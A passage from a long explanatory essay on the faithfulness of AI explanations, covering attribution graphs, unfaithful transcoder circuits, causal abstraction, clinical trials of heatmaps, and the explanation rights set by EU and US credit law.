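The lender example shows why an exact match on one input is not enough. For the applicant with all three features, the global linear surrogate's score is 0.75 points too low. Adding a constant 0.75 to the surrogate produces the simpler loan formula, 1.5 × income + 1.5 × record + 2 × home. This formula gets her score right but wrongly implies that the lender would still approve her without an income.

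Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing features inside the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in "36+59", Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

They also ran broader tests on the small model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

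These checks are less demanding than they look. With attention fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct arrow between two features, so only the indirect effects test the graph. In their case studies, the researchers also usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest. The evidence supports a graph's broad outline over short distances better than it supports long chains of steps.

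### When a small error hides a different mechanism

Even an explanation with zero error can describe the wrong mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs with zero error for all 16 possible inputs, yet none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs directly to the answer. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network, so the second step matters, but the explanation leaves it out.

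The penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it also contribute to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating a new feature in a later layer adds more. A per-layer transcoder, whose features contribute only to their own layer, did find the second step.

The same study compared the two kinds of transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model that has memorised the MIT software licence. The per-layer version explained the model's prediction of "sell" in the licence partly by features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer version had no such features and suggested pure memorisation. The intervention is evidence that the cross-layer account omits something real, but it doesn't prove the account wrong, because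 nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

One reader objected that such unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants predictions, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to know whether a model reasons or looks up answers, since the lender's stored table makes no wrong predictions.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a network that computes absolute values, with one input making up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, although the network treats it like any other. As a possible remedy, he also trained the transcoder to match the network's gradients, and the special feature disappeared. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder should match a real network's gradients perfectly.

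Models designed to be easier to interpret may have the same problem. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* examines transformers that other researchers had trained with most weights set to zero, and presents evidence that the simple circuits extracted from them do not reflect the models' true computations.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simpler description is true of a network's workings. The description is an algorithm with a few variables, and a mapping τ translates the activations of a group of neurons into a value for each variable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call a mapping consistent if computing and translating give the same result in either order:

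τ(network's next state) = algorithm's next step applied to τ(network's present state)

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether an algorithm describes what a network computes. They run the network on one input, replace the activations of one group of neurons with those from a second input, and compute the resulting output. They then make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. If it is 1 for every variable and every possible swap, the description is exactly true of the network in this sense. If it is lower, the description is at best approximately true.

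Replacing an intermediate result can distinguish two programs that give the same score to every applicant. Suppose one program first works out the lender's 3 points for income and record together, and then adds the points for a home. An applicant who has only a home gets 0 in the first step. If that 0 is replaced with the 3 from an applicant who has an income and a clean record but no home, the program gives 3 + 2 = 5, as a two-step description predicts. A program that uses the stored table has no first-step result to replace. It has only the finished score, and replacing that with the other applicant's score gives 3.

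A shorter description can also pass. "Approve if income and record are both yes" matches the two-step program's decision after all 64 possible swaps of the first-step result among the eight applicants. It leaves out homes but is exactly true of how the program reaches its decisions.

"Approve if there is a steady income" does worse. If we swap only the income answer, the rule matches in 48 of 64 cases, an accuracy of 0.75. "Refuse everyone" would score the same, so this accuracy doesn't show that the rule is a fair approximation.

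### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one description may pass these tests. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces some behaviour of the whole. Méloux and colleagues asked whether the field's own criteria pick out a single circuit and a single algorithm. They used networks small enough to search thoroughly, starting with an XOR network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

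They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. This produced 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

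Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

Some of these explanations conflict less than one would expect from the numbers. Two circuits can each be enough to compute XOR, just as an applicant with neither an income nor a clean record could be refused on either ground. Running a circuit on its own also shows what the circuit can do, but not whether the full network relies on it. The 159 mappings are more troubling because they passed tests that intervened on the network itself, yet they support two different algorithms.

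One reply is that toy networks are unrepresentative. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on riddles, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from an easier question that had a different answer ("Simba" in this example). This made the models prefer the wrong answer in 28 of 32 riddles, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

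Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the model's preferred answer. So finding a group of neurons that changes an answer does not show that the model depends on that group alone. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure, though Yavuz calls this finding exploratory.

Another experiment by Yavuz exposed a weakness in the usual control, which is a comparison with random neurons. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions about capitals also had almost no effect. The selected neurons mattered to the answer, but there was no sign that they carried information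 about the particular city.

A second reply is that different circuits may be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with one kind of word generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own circuits were not interchangeable, so researchers have to test this for each task.

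A third reply is that a network implements one algorithm, even if researchers can't prove which one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour. They define a faithful explanation as one that matches the network's activations at each layer, not just its outputs. This stricter standard would rule out many of the rival circuits. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) objects that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help, because two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other.

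Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the model. Users could then at least ask for a stable explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that rewording the prompts can markedly change the extracted circuit and proposes guarantees against this, though a stable circuit could still be one of several possible explanations.

### Explanations that models write about themselves

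Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Its reply is easy to read but comes with no measure of its error, and it may describe a method the model did not use. If Haiku said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, the interventions on its rough-size and last-digit paths would be evidence against that explanation. The basic test is to change one factor in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions that factor.

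Recent work suggests that language models have some, but limited, access to their own internal states. In October 2025, Anthropic reported evidence that language models can introspect on these states. Its later paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) found that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, and that much more processing happens automatically. If a factor affects the answer through that automatic processing, the model may leave it out of an explanation that otherwise sounds sincere.

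## What different uses of an explanation require

How much error people can accept in an explanation depends on what they use it for. If a language model leaves a factor out of its explanation, an engineer may still get a useful lead from the rest, but the same omission could do harm in a letter explaining a loan refusal to the applicant. Four common uses are finding faults in a model, helping a professional decide, telling a person why she was refused, and advising her what to change.

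### Finding faults in a model

An engineer looking for faults can tolerate many false alarms, since she can test each one and rule it out. A missed fault is worse, because nothing prompts her to look further. If a fifth of all models rely on a serious shortcut, and an explanation method reveals 60% of these without raising any false alarms, about 9% of the models that look clean will still have a shortcut. The experiments with planted hospital tags suggest that real methods can do much worse when the user doesn't know what to look for.

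An explanation that is wrong more often for one group is a particular problem for an auditor checking for discrimination, because that may be the group she is trying to protect. In 2022 Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues found that surrogates can match a black box less closely for some groups than for others. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 95% of predictions overall might agree on 97% of the majority's cases but only 77% of the cases from a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants.

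### Helping a doctor decide

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2026) defends approximate explanations on the grounds that they can improve doctors' functional understanding of a black box, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify the decisions they make with AI.

Functional understanding here means, roughly, being able to predict how the output would change if the input changed. The preprint of *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites a 2021 study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people do this. Wang and Yin tested four kinds of explanation on predictions of reoffending and of forest type. Lists of feature contributions were useful for reoffending, where people had some knowledge of their own. For forests, which people knew little about, many of the explanations had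 none of the benefits the study tested for. This suggests that explanations may help doctors more than patients, who usually know less about medicine.

The claim about accuracy relies mainly on a 2024 experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays using a network's predictions, and some also saw heatmaps. Those with heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). They were more likely to follow the network when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

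A 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues was less favourable. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from X-rays and written case histories. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

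| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models' heatmaps highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong. Yet the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, and that difference may be due to chance.

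Explanations can also raise a team's accuracy while making doctors accept more wrong outputs. For a yes/no diagnosis,

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of cases the model gets right, a is how often the doctor follows it when it is right, and b is how often she follows it when it is wrong. Suppose an explanation contains no information but is persuasive, and raises both a and b by 10 percentage points. If the model is right 90% of the time, the team's accuracy rises by 8 points. If the model is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because a new hospital uses different scanners, accuracy falls by 2 points. A trial with a good model can therefore find a benefit from an explanation that would do harm as soon as the model got worse.

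Something similar may have happened in a 2024 study by Drew Prinster and colleagues, in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some explanations marked the relevant part of the image, and others showed typical images from other patients. When the advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with the marked images and 85.3% with the comparison images. When the advice was wrong, they were right in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, respectively. Physicians also accepted the advice faster with the marked images, whether or not it was correct.

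The difference on wrong advice is small. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported a clearer effect in 2021, among non-experts who judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission test questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

Hatherley and his coauthors acknowledge such results. They cite a study in which explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking carefully. They also cite a 2021 fraud detection study by Sérgio Jesus and colleagues as a case in which explanations made a team perform worse, but its results are more favorable to explanations than that. The fraud analysts were most accurate when they saw no model output and least accurate when they saw only the model's score. Adding an explanation to the score recovered some of the lost accuracy.

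Meta-analyses have found little benefit from explanations on average. In 2022 Max Schemmer and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between people who saw predictions with explanations and those who saw only predictions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 studies. Teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and explanations did not significantly change this.

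Both meta-analyses include many tasks outside medicine, and explanations could help in some settings even if their average effect is near zero. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that explanations can help, and Senoner's experiment supports that. But a hospital has no reason to expect a particular method to help until it has tried the method with its own doctors, including on cases where the model is wrong.

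None of these trials tested whether the explanations were faithful. A heatmap that marks a lesion will help a radiologist find it even if the network relied on something else. For this use, an explanation can misdescribe the computation without doing harm, unless it makes a wrong prediction look well founded. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring doctors to record their own judgement before they see the model's prediction, or to wait 30 seconds to see it.

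### Whether reliability is enough

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods give doctors false hope. When a model classifies a patient as having pneumonia, a heatmap may highlight part of a lung, but it does not show whether the model responded to fluid there or to a pattern of pixels with no medical meaning. Doctors will tend to assume that the model responded to what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues added that even an accurate account of how a model reached its output gives a doctor no reason to believe the output. They recommended thorough validation instead, on both the hospital's own data and data from elsewhere.

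Some philosophers go further and hold that a doctor needs only evidence that a diagnostic model is reliable. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials have shown that they work, and the same standard could apply to these models.

But a reliability figure is an average, and the doctor has to decide about one patient. Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients, a doctor is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right 68% of the time. A doctor who always defers to the model will do better than one who always overrules it, but she will be wrong in nearly a third of the disagreements. An explanation that helped her recognise some of those cases would let her do better than always deferring. Reliability can also fall without warning, as it did when the COVID-19 networks were given X-rays from new hospitals.

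Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, find limits in both positions. They propose adding institutional explanations, such as why doctors should trust the company that built the system, what it did to avoid bias, and how it worked with the people who use the system. The third claim in the Hastings Center article, that approximate explanations help doctors justify their decisions, depends on combining them with such information. That seems right, though most of the justification then comes from the information about reliability. If a heatmap leads a radiologist to a lesion she can see for herself, the lesion justifies her decision.

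The value of an explanation also depends on how much time there is to consider it. Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler (2024) argue in *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?* that in urgent care, a well-designed black box may be ethically preferable to a worse-designed explainable system that does not work as promised. For decisions that a doctor and patient can discuss, *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* favours practical, incomplete explanations combined with comprehensive validation in real clinics.

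### Reasons owed to a refused applicant

Fleisher defends LIME as a way to understand a black-box model, and he concedes that justifying a decision is different. Anyone justifying a decision has to state the factors that actually led to it. An idealised model that distorts those factors may help an engineer understand the black box, but a lender cannot use it to justify refusing a particular person a loan.

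This may seem to conflict with the distinction philosophers draw between motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which someone acted, and normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of acting. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) applies this distinction to machine learning and argues that developers should aim for justifiable systems. On this view, explanations need motivating reasons and justifications need normative ones, so a good reason could justify a decision even if it played no part in it.

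A footnote in the Hastings Center article's preprint illustrates the problem with such a reason. A manager rejects a proposal for new equipment and says that there is no budget, when in fact he fears for his own position. The lack of money may be a good reason to say no, but if someone finds the money, the manager will still refuse.

"Justify" can mean two things here. A regulator who asks whether a loan refusal was acceptable wants good reasons for it, while an applicant who asks why the lender refused her wants the reason the lender acted on. Fleisher's condition applies to the applicant's question.

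Suppose the lender's applicant, who has a steady income and a home but a poor repayment record, also has large debts. A refusal letter citing her debts would give a respectable reason, but the lender never asks about debts. She might spend two years paying them off and then be refused again.

A letter to her can leave out details such as the 2 points for a home and the multiplication in the formula. But it can't name a factor that the lender didn't use, and it can't leave out one that she might have grounds to contest.

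### What the law requires

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing.

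The firm gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. It indicated that CK's credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had classified her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could, however, find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the discrepancy in her case was real, the firm would have to explain that too.

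So the ruling allows incomplete explanations, but its wording hardly allows false ones. A verified counterfactual could satisfy it. A chart of LIME's coefficients would be harder to defend, because it describes a linear model that nobody applied to the customer. The Court did not name specific explanation methods, and a national court might be more lenient towards a close approximation.

CK would also have had trouble checking whatever the firm told her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court did not adopt the expert's list of disclosures. If a company claims that information is a trade secret or contains other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer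 may see. The regulator or court can therefore check the explanation even if the customer cannot.

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right, set out in the current text of *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. A person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, this one covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

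Article 86 became applicable on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The European Union had amended the Act that July to postpone most duties concerning these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. The article's effect before December 2027 is still unclear, because the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed. The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market before that date unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by a 2030 deadline. On a plain reading, a bank that kept an old scoring model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

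AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article's phrase "main elements" allows simplification, and courts will have to settle how much.

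US credit law is more specific about what an explanation must contain. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

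Under the commentary, lenders may choose how to identify the principal reasons. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, then name the factors on which she falls furthest short. This works well for a scorecard that gives each factor its own points, but not for the invented lender, which awards 3 points for income and record jointly and scores neither separately.

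Such a lender has to decide how to divide a joint shortfall, and a Shapley split can hide the factor most worth correcting, as in the credit notices that Shanklin and colleagues criticised. An interpretable model, which Rudin would require wherever it performs equally well, would let everyone see the joint term, but the lender would still have to choose which reasons to put in the letter.

### Advice on what to change

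An applicant who asks what to do next needs a prediction about her own future. Researchers call actions that would reverse a decision "recourse." A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the model's input that would reverse the decision, but it may not give her recourse, because the action she takes to make that change may alter other inputs as well.

Suppose another lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to twice her years in her present job, and approves anyone who reaches 50. An applicant who earns £36,000 and has been in her job for five years scores 46. The counterfactual that she would have been approved on £40,000 is exactly true. She then finds a job that pays £42,000 and applies again, but her years in the job are now zero, so her score falls to 42.

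A model can also rely on a feature that does not cause the outcome. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models trained on hospital records that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Those patients died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively. It was true of the model that a patient's predicted risk would be lower if he had asthma, but a doctor who took this as medical guidance would have sent home someone in danger.

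CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research group on AI in healthcare, discusses the worry that clinicians will mistake the causes of a model's output for causes in the world. It replies that clinicians are used to nuance and can allow for this danger once they understand it. That is plausible for asthma, where any doctor would see that the causal reading is absurd, but less so for a new biomarker that nobody has studied or for a loan applicant with no training.

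Even if the advice is correct when given, the lender may retrain its model while the applicant is saving, and the change that would have been enough in March may not be enough in September. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then sometimes have to lend to people it would refuse under its newer model.

A counterfactual can also omit the main reason for a refusal, because it gives only the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least 100 points and an applicant has 95. A default on her file lowered her score by 40 points, and every £100 of savings adds 1 point. The smallest change is £500 more in savings, so her letter mentions only that. But the default took away eight times as many points as she needed, and if it was recorded by mistake, correcting it would raise her score to 135.

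Under the US rules, the lender would have to name the default. The European ruling accepts counterfactuals, but it also requires that people can understand which of their data the company used. She would not learn that from a letter that mentions only savings.

The advice about savings might still get her the loan. She could borrow £500 from a relative, put it in her account and reapply. She would be no better able to repay the loan, and she would owe the relative money too. The mistaken default would also stay on her file, where the next lender could see it.
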